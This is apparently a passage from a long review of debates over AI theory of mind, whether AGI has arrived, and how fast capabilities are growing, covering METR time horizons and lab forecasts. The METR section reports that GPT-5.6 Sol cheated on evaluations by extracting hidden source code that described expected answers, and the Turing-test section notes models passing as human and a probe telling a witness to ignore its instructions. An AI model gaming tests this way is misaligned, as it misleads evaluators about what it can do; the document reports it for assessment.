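This may help to explain the SimpleToM results. A mechanism that detects a difference between Mary's information and the facts would be enough to answer whether she knows about the mould. Predicting that she will pay also requires working out how she will act on what she believes. This explanation is a guess, because Sahin and colleagues studied a classic false-belief task, not the SimpleToM stories. But Gu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B, which recognised what characters knew in 93.5% of stories and predicted their behaviour in only 35.3%. Researchers could therefore test the explanation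 by running the same analysis on that model for all three questions about Mary.

### Memorised patterns, a fragile ability or human level

Simple memorisation explains GPT-3.5's mistakes fairly well, but it doesn't fit GPT-4, which handled new stories as well as published ones and usually passed Kosinski's controls. It is harder to rule out that a model learned associations, for instance that people in stories who leave a room tend to be wrong about it later. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) suggests testing whether such associative learning could produce the models' answers. It compares the debate to research on animals, where scientists try to exclude simpler explanations before crediting an animal with theory of mind.

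There is also some evidence that current systems have human-level theory of mind. GPT-4 beat adults at irony and hints, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full 2 points. On tests of emotional intelligence, which overlap with theory of mind, six models averaged 81% and people 56%, according to a study cited in *Can large language models reproduce humans’ perspective-dependent judgements of gratitude?* But the human figure came from the studies that first validated those tests, so the people and the models took the tests under different conditions. And a system with human-level theory of mind across the board would not expect the neighbour to run from a snake that the neighbour can't see.

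The evidence on models up to GPT-5 best supports a real but fragile theory of mind ability. Models could usually say what somebody knew, even in unfamiliar stories, but often failed to use that knowledge unless reminded. GPT-4o also failed to apply the same principles when Muchovej and colleagues changed the details of a situation. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes another test, ExploreToM, which uses a program to search for stories that models find hard to follow. GPT-4o scored only slightly above chance on them. Because the program looks for stories that models get wrong, this result shows how badly a model can do rather than how well it usually does.

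Most researchers who have written about the question are sceptical that language models have theory of mind, according to *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026), but many of them were writing about GPT-4o or older models. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and leading models have since improved greatly at other tasks that exposed their weaknesses. On ARC-AGI-3, they went from under 1% to nearly 100% in eight months. GPT-5's scores on SimpleToM are therefore weak evidence about GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2. Those models may well have closed the gap between knowing what someone thinks and using that knowledge, but high scores on other benchmarks wouldn't show it, because GPT-5 also scored highly on other benchmarks and still had the gap.

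### A test that could decide

In March 2026, Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of five faculties, including social cognition, that existing tests covered least well, according to Burnell and colleagues.

A test of theory of mind in AI systems should use unpublished material in several formats, so that a system can't pass just by remembering answers or practising one kind of story. Each situation should come with linked questions about what a person believes, what they will do and whether their behaviour makes sense, along with a control version in which the person knows the truth. The system should get credit only if it answers the whole set correctly without being reminded to think about beliefs.

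People should answer the same questions, including any altered ones, since Strachan and colleagues found that people get many of the altered ones wrong. The test should also have far more than 32 sets. With 1,000 independent sets, the margin of error around a human score of 87.5% would shrink to about 2 points either way.

Part of the test should also be live. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) assesses whether models can plan and act to make someone else believe something, and *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (2026) evaluates models while they interact with people. A tutoring test could combine the two. Each pupil would have a different mistaken rule, such as adding fractions by adding the numerators and denominators separately, and the model would have ten minutes to discover the mistake and correct it. The score would be the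 number of new problems the pupil could solve afterwards, compared with the number solved by pupils of human tutors.

The rival explanations predict different results:

- **Memorised patterns.** The system does well on familiar kinds of story and much worse on unfamiliar ones, while people's scores fall much less.
- **A fragile ability.** The system can say what the pupil has misunderstood when asked, but often teaches as if it didn't know.
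- **Human-level theory of mind.** The system matches people on the linked questions, and its pupils learn as much as theirs do.

Even if the system matched people on all of this, it might still not work out what others think in the way people do. Finding out whether it does would take experiments like Sahin and colleagues', run on the same questions.

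## The case that AGI has already arrived

People who believe AGI already exists disagree about when it arrived. Some date it to the chatbots of 2023, others to the models of early 2026 or to GPT-6 Astra that September. Weaknesses such as GPT-5's trouble with social situations don't refute their argument, because its best-known versions don't require an AGI to match people at everything.

### General since 2023

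In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that language models, unlike any earlier program, can attempt a task nobody planned for, as long as a user can describe it. In one of their examples, the user makes up the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "give" and "take", and asks the model for some. A narrow program does only the tasks its engineers planned for. MYCIN, from the 1970s, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments. A program trained on several tasks is still limited in this way, because its engineers chose the tasks.

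The models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, among other faults. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied that fixing every fault, including those that people share, would take a superintelligence. They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was already general, though modern computers are far faster and more reliable.

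The comparison between GPT-4 and ENIAC is weaker than it looks. With enough time and storage, ENIAC could in principle run any program that a modern computer can, but nobody has shown that GPT-4, given more time, could do what GPT-6 Astra does. Alan Turing gave an exact meaning to a "universal" computing machine, but in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing would have applied the same idea to intelligence.

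The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within days in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). He compared the essay to older false hopes, such as Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer to solve. He has also said that language models have "no actual idea what they are saying or doing", and that a robust AI needs machinery for manipulating symbols.

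Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish two versions of this criticism. If Marcus means that language models will never pass a good test of intelligence, testing will settle the question. If he means that a system that passes still wouldn't count because of how it works, they disagree, and say that anyone dissatisfied with the result should improve the test. This is a good answer if AGI is defined only by what a system can do. But it didn't show that the models of 2023 had passed a good test, and Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 only 27 points out of 100.

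Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He told Musser in September 2026 that "we got AGI when we started to have language". In people, language is a separate ability, so someone who loses it through brain damage may still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models have no such separation, so a model that masters language gains a much broader ability.

### Conversation and expert-level work

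The case for a later date depends less on how many tasks a model can attempt than on how well it does them. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are AGI by reasonable standards. The four researchers, two of them philosophers, take as their standard the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They want to judge machines as we judge other people, by how they converse and solve problems, without examining their inner workings.

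Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of evidence:

1. **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. **Expert level:** olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think the best models had reached the first two by early 2026. They don't think AGI requires the third, since very few people reach it. For the same reason, they don't think an AGI has to be free of errors or good at everything.

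They argue that many objections to AI would also disqualify people. Models make things up, but people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent. Although models usually wait for instructions, the Oracle of Delphi also answered only when asked.

Several commenters at Daily Nous thought these replies were too quick. One pointed out that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly which topics they are weak on, whereas a language model's mistakes are hard to predict. Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call it bias to insist on human tasks that require a body. Will Conner thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals when circumstances change, and found little argument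 against this in the commentary.

Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A machine could look up its replies in an enormous table that lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation. It would behave just like an intelligent person, but the only intelligence involved would belong to whoever wrote the table. Maudlin thinks we can infer intelligence from another person's behaviour partly because we know they have a human brain and aren't cheating. He doesn't think it is biased to want more evidence from a machine that engineers built to produce humanlike text.

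The look-up table shows that a machine can give good answers without being intelligent in Maudlin's sense. This point matters less to someone who wants to know what a machine can do, since an employer could get excellent work from such a table.

A more practical weakness is that the expert level counts a model's best performances. Human abilities tend to occur together, so we can rightly assume that a person with an olympiad medal can also remember yesterday's conversation. GPT-5, however, got full marks for mathematics in Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme and none for storing new memories. Chen and colleagues accept much weaker evidence from people than machines have already provided, but the same evidence tells us much more about a person than about a machine.

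### The Turing test

Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found too vague. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which. The questions can be about anything, so Turing thought the test would cover almost every field of human activity.

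Some experiments have used an easier version of the Turing test with a single witness, which means a trusting interrogator can call everyone human. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) found that participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and actual people 67% of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2025) therefore used Turing's two-witness design in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid studies. Interrogators conversed with a human and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the witness they thought was human. The table shows how often they chose the machine across 1,023 games.

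| Machine | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without one | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without one | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A result near 50% could mean that the interrogators were guessing. To check this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and interrogators usually recognised it as the machine. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person almost three times out of four, which is more often than guessing would explain.

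The persona was an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4.5 won twice as often with this persona as without it. The model's knowledge and reasoning were the same in both cases, so the test partly measures how well a model can play a role.

Turing predicted in his paper that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, though he didn't set a pass mark. Even without a persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 stayed within the 70% limit overall, with interrogators right about 64% and 62% of the time, but ELIZA did not.

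The interrogators also made less use of the test than Turing had hoped. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They most often explained their choices by citing a witness's writing style. Saying something strange, or telling the witness to ignore its instructions, worked better but was rare. A machine could also do badly by knowing too much. One interrogator judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something that any AI should know.

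GPT-4.5's success is good evidence that a language model can pass for a person in a short chat, which takes some skill at making people believe something false. But it is weak evidence of general intelligence. An hour-long test by interrogators who knew the weaknesses of language models would be much harder, and closer to what Turing had in mind.

### "The AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left users to decide.

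Siegler recounts that a reporter asked Brockman for a formal declaration that AGI had arrived, and Brockman did not give one. OpenAI's launch announcement calls Astra the "world's most intelligent and aligned model" but doesn't call it AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently dismissed the term as "irrelevant" marketing.

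Brockman had explained the idea of an era more fully before the launch, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as the arrival of AGI, but that this hadn't happened. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. This is a prediction about what people will call AGI, so it could be right even if Astra doesn't meet a particular definition.

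Jensen Huang of Nvidia was less cautious, writing on social media on 7 September that "AGI has arrived". He has an obvious interest in the announcement, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more on the way (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such announcement of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents, which is a much looser test than any of the usual definitions, since a program can be popular because it does one thing well.

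The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, replied on 10 September. It knew of no test that everyone accepts, so it judged Astra against tests that researchers had proposed. It found evidence of ability in several areas, including reasoning, computer use and science, but noted that nobody had directly tested Astra in others. It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI had just announced a solution to a famous mathematical problem, but a more capable internal model had found it, and Astra had only helped put it into a form that a computer could check.

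Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such an example would show that Astra can't do everything people can, but Brockman hadn't claimed it could, and Chen and colleagues don't require that of AGI.

### Mathematics and the creativity objection

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser after using Astra that it lacked a creative spark. He said it worked faster than he could but did nothing he couldn't have done himself.

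The objection that machines can't create anything is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he never finished, could not originate anything. A machine passes the Lovelace Test, which is on the AGI Society's list, if it produces something its designers cannot explain from its design. Language models may pass too easily. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* commentary, told Johnson that researchers don't understand why their systems succeeded, and this is true even when a model writes a dull poem.

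New mathematics is better evidence, because a model can't have memorised the proof of an open problem and a computer can check whether the proof is correct.

The most famous example is the Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI announced in September. The problem is to determine whether the equations for fluid flow allow a flow that starts smoothly to break down. The AGI Society considers the result relevant evidence of the abilities OpenAI is developing, even though Astra did not find the proof.

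Astra has also contributed to smaller results. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that figure to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186, according to OpenAI, and also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. Few people could have done this, even if Goertzel found nothing in his own use of Astra that he couldn't do himself.

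These results refute the claim that AI cannot produce anything new. Maudlin's look-up table can't explain them either, because nobody could have entered a proof in the table before it was found. Critics can still make the narrower objection that people chose the problems and may have suggested some of the ideas. But a graduate student who proves a conjecture a supervisor suggested has still done original work, and human mathematicians also build on other people's methods.

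Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. A system that can check its own proofs can discard thousands of failed attempts and keep the one that works. Novels can't be checked this way, so success in mathematics is much weaker evidence that AI can write an original novel.

### The ten Marcus–Brundage tasks

Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks. He and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had drawn it up for a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They specified that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, as the AGI Society notes. In shortened form, the tasks are:

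1. Watch a new film, follow its twists, know when to laugh and summarise it accurately.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about its plot and characters that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
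6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays with little or no human help.
9. Make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries with little or no human help.
10. Convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

By December 2026, AI had a strong claim to the tenth of these and arguable claims to the fourth and ninth. For the tenth, Astra helped put OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check, though "any proof" is a demanding standard. For the fourth, leading models have nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, but its games are much simpler than most commercial ones. The ninth depends on whether a famous theorem counts as a scientific discovery and on how much help the AI had.

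Several of the others may already be within reach. Summarising a new film or writing an accurate obituary doesn't sound harder than what current models do every day, but someone would have to test whether they can do it reliably. Code looks like a clearer failure. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 74.1% of the tasks on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, which is impressive but too low to count as reliable. If AI fails at code, it can reach eight only by also writing a prize-worthy book or screenplay.

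The list also mixes very different standards, from following a film, which most people can do, to winning a Nobel Prize, which hardly anyone could. A system that did the first six tasks and the tenth would fall short of the required number with only seven, even though almost no human could do as much.

### GPT-6 Astra by each definition

In the table below, "untested" means that nobody has published the result that the definition calls for.

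| Definition | Verdict on Astra | Reason | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: does tasks that nobody trained it for | Met | It learned unfamiliar games without instructions | Words: whether this is enough |
| Morris and colleagues, Emerging level | Met | ChatGPT had reached this level in 2023 | Words: whether the lowest level deserves the name |
| Chen and colleagues: conversation and expert-level work | Met | They thought earlier models qualified | Words: whether a few great strengths are enough |
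| The Turing test | Untested | GPT-4.5 passed, but Astra has no published result | Facts, then whether the test shows intelligence |
| Morris and colleagues, Competent level | Untested | They give no list of tasks | Both: which tasks to use, and how Astra would do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: full marks in ten domains | Untested | No published score | Facts, especially about memory |
| Burnell and colleagues: above the median in all ten faculties | Untested | No published profile | Facts |
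| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as people | Untested | It has matched people only on simple games | Facts |
| Marcus and Brundage: eight of ten tasks | Not met | AI has done about three at most | Facts, mainly about reliability |
| The common definition: any intellectual task a person can do | Not met | It failed to do some of Epoch AI's work to the standard required of staff | Words: whether "any" is too strict |
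| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms people at most valuable work | Not met | Its work still needs too much correction, and many jobs are physical | Words: whether paid work is the right measure |

Astra meets three of these definitions and fails three, and nobody can yet say whether it meets the other five. Much older models could have met most of the three, so people who accept those definitions had no particular reason to wait until September 2026 to say AGI had arrived. Brockman could defend an "AGI era" by pointing to the first three rows, but the definition in OpenAI's own Charter is in the last row.

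Two articles from early 2026, *AGI is Here* and one by Todd, used such different standards for AGI that they could have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about whether it had arrived. Both discussed that year's models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, and described them as excellent at coding. *AGI is Here* required an AGI to think, plan, pursue goals and make a meaningful attempt at most human tasks. It concluded that the models were a "minimum viable AGI", and attributed their inability to make a peanut butter sandwich mostly to the software around them. Todd compared the models with skilled people and concluded that they were not AGI, because they were still worse than almost everyone at projects lasting more than a few days. He also thought the surrounding software was no excuse, because building it is part of the challenge.

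They also disagreed about the effect of calling the models AGI. *AGI is Here* used the term in the hope of alerting people to the danger and getting them to act. Todd feared that people who heard AGI had arrived but saw little change around them would conclude that it was nothing to worry about.

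## The case that AGI is a few years away

Todd did not think the models of early 2026 were AGI, but he saw about a 25% chance that AI could automate AI research before 2029, and thought fully general AI might follow soon after. Like Todd, people who expect AGI within a few years often accept that current systems fall short but argue that the gap is closing fast.

AI has become more capable as companies have trained models with more computing power and better methods. These gains multiply, so if a company triples its computing power and better methods make each unit of it three times as useful, the effect is like using nine times as much. Companies are still adding computing power and improving their methods, and AI now does some of the research behind those improvements. Proponents argue that if this continues, AI will soon be able to do the remaining things that people can do.

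### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of this progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has an even chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

1. Skilled people attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
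2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes people, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 1/2), and *b* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer.

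The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

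In January, METR (2026) calculated that horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023. By spring the best models were reaching the limit of the test, since only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR added much longer tasks for its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the report found models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

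Cheating makes some horizons even less certain. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating count as failures, 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

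### The horizon at 80% success

Few employers would accept work that fails half the time, so METR also calculates an 80% horizon from the same curve. Metavert lists these figures from METR's data, with 95% uncertainty ranges in brackets:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
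| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

In September, Huxiu reported a drop from 12 hours to 70 minutes as a GPT-6 result. In METR's data, those figures are for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from seven months earlier.

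The 80% horizon is usually about a sixth as long as the 50% horizon, and METR finds that both grow at very similar rates. If so, requiring more reliability delays each milestone but doesn't stop progress towards it. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

### From a week to a month

A month of work is about 160 hours, four times a 40-hour week, so a model with a one-week horizon is two doublings away from a one-month horizon. At 3.6 months each, two doublings take just over seven months. At the slower rate since 2019, about 6.5 months each, they take 13. If Astra's 80% horizon is a sixth of a week, or 6.7 hours, it has to grow 24-fold to reach a month, which takes about 4.6 doublings. Counting from Astra's release on 3 September 2026 gives these dates:

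| Month-long tasks | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | April 2027 | October 2027 |
| At 80% success | January 2028 | February 2029 |

Recent evidence favours the faster rate. In March, Cotra (2026) calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra had forecast 24 hours. By METR's estimate, Astra passed both figures in September.

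The rate also seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between people would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. That would move the dates in the table by about four months at the faster rate and eight at the slower.

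However, some tenfold increases in time horizon are easier to achieve than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This may have exaggerated progress in 2024, when the best models were crossing the 3-to-30-minute range, but it can't explain the growth in time horizons since then, from about half an hour to about a week.

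An AI with a one-month horizon on software tasks would not be AGI by any of the usual definitions, and nobody knows what horizon would be enough even to replace a company's programmers. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had used horizons to predict when AI could replace them. In April one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). If horizons double every four months, that judgment alone makes the predicted date about six months earlier. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

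### The Epoch Capabilities Index and TasteVal

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines multiple benchmarks, so it can keep rising after any one of them is saturated. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026, and GPT-6.2 roughly tied it. At that rate, the best score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 168 by November 2026, so the record was about five months ahead of the trend.

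That lead is not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Lee gives Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Epoch AI listed it at 169 in November. Astra's performance also varies by subject, which a single score doesn't show. Lee reports that it scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows what score would amount to AGI. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same increase in temperature. A gain of fourteen points might be a large improvement in one year and a small one in another. Epoch AI did find faster progress on three measures it chose, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. Companies can train models in such subjects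 by rewarding correct answers, so progress there may be a poor guide to progress elsewhere.

Researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI models do this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed the experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments every time. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by the 24 recruited experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

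### How AI speeds up AI research

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Some of these tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

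In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined Anthropic's internal data. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its conclusions.

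Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the rate of progress:

1. Progress comes from both computing power and better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power still grows at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Cotra allows for two to three times.
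2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of discovery is proportional to √(work × computing power). Without extra computing power, discovering things two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first. After several months of faster progress, the figure may therefore be about ten.

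Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. This seems to support the estimate, but METR (2026) found in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge such effects. Cotra works for METR but did not take part in the November assessment.

### Forecasts with dates

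| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Early 2026 | AGI | Possibly within five years |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026 | An internal system he would be willing to call AGI | By the end of 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Reported in September 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
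| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | November 2026 | A "high risk" of an AI takeover | Within three years |

Todd reports Hassabis's forecast, and Huxiu reports Altman's and Amodei's. Hassabis usually uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Amodei dislikes the term and describes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacentre". Altman's forecast depends on what he is willing to call AGI, so it would be hard to prove wrong. At about the same time, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company was 80% of the way to AGI.

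These people run companies that sell AI and need investors to pay for computing power. Anthropic has just offered its shares to the public. The company heads also see unreleased models before anyone else does, so their forecasts are worth knowing but need support from people with less to gain.

The AI Futures Project became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that follows AI's progress to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but thought it more likely than not to come later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. Their forecasts have also moved a good deal since the scenario was published. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AI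 that could replace all of a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They mean that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than only the best human researchers in the world. Before METR's assessment of Anthropic, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. So the change in the forecast rests largely on METR's report, whose best evidence is secret.

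Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave his warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, according to Forbes Australia. The warning is not a forecast of AGI, because an AI might be able to take control of computer networks but still be unable to do many ordinary jobs, and an AGI might never try to take over.

### Whether the measured tasks resemble real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how people often share METR's graph to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the human workforce. METR warns against that conclusion. Its original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people who set the task times were new to the project, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new contractor than for an experienced employee. AI does worse on messier tasks. It also does worse when people judge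 the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks.

METR's November report included work that requires more judgment. Models had to design tests of AI that METR could use in its research, but its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports, however, that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

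Opus 5.5 may do better on *TasteVal* because an experiment soon shows whether an idea worked, whereas a new test of AI can run without errors and still measure nothing useful.

OpenAI published data on its own work in *Research acceleration* (2026), a follow-up to its September announcement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. These figures suggest a 50% horizon of less than four hours on OpenAI's own research, under a tenth of the work week in METR's report.

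Naam (2026), an author and investor, makes a similar comparison at 80% success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam estimates that the horizon on real work is 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap may come from the tasks rather than the models. If one request in five is impossible or too vague for anyone to do, even a perfect system will succeed only 80% of the time.

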